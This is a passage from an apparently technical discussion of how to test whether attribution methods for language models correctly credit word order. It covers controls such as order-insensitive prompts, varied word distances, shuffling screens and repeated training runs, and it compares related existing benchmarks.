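If $F$ is +5 for the original and −3 for the swapped version, the effect of order is 4, and the remaining 1 is a preference for "lawyers" that doesn't depend on order. Over many such prompts, a method's total credit for order should rise and fall with this effect. Requiring the credit to equal the effect would be too strict. In the table above, the two places receive 0.5 in total, although the effect of order is 3.

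Several controls are necessary:

- Some prompts should contain words whose order doesn't matter, such as the items of a shopping list, to catch methods that give credit to order everywhere.
- The distance between the two words and their place in the prompt should vary, because a method might do well only when they are adjacent or near the end.
- The model must really use order. Han and Kim's screen for this compares its performance on real and shuffled sequences. If shuffling makes no difference, there is nothing for an attribution to find.
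- Each fine-tuned model needs several training runs. In Han and Kim's study, three runs for one protein gave almost the same attribution result (0.48 to 0.49), but two more gave 0.32 and 0.27, with hardly any change in accuracy.

Parts of such a test already exist for autoregressive models. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* scrambles expressions without changing their words, but it measures the models, not their attributions. The benchmark of Pramanik and colleagues marks which words matter for an answer, but not whether their order matters. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* comes closest because it scores the items of a prompt in many orders, with 50 reshuffles within each of six patterns. Comparing an item's score at each position with the measured effect of moving it there would directly test whether the scores track order.
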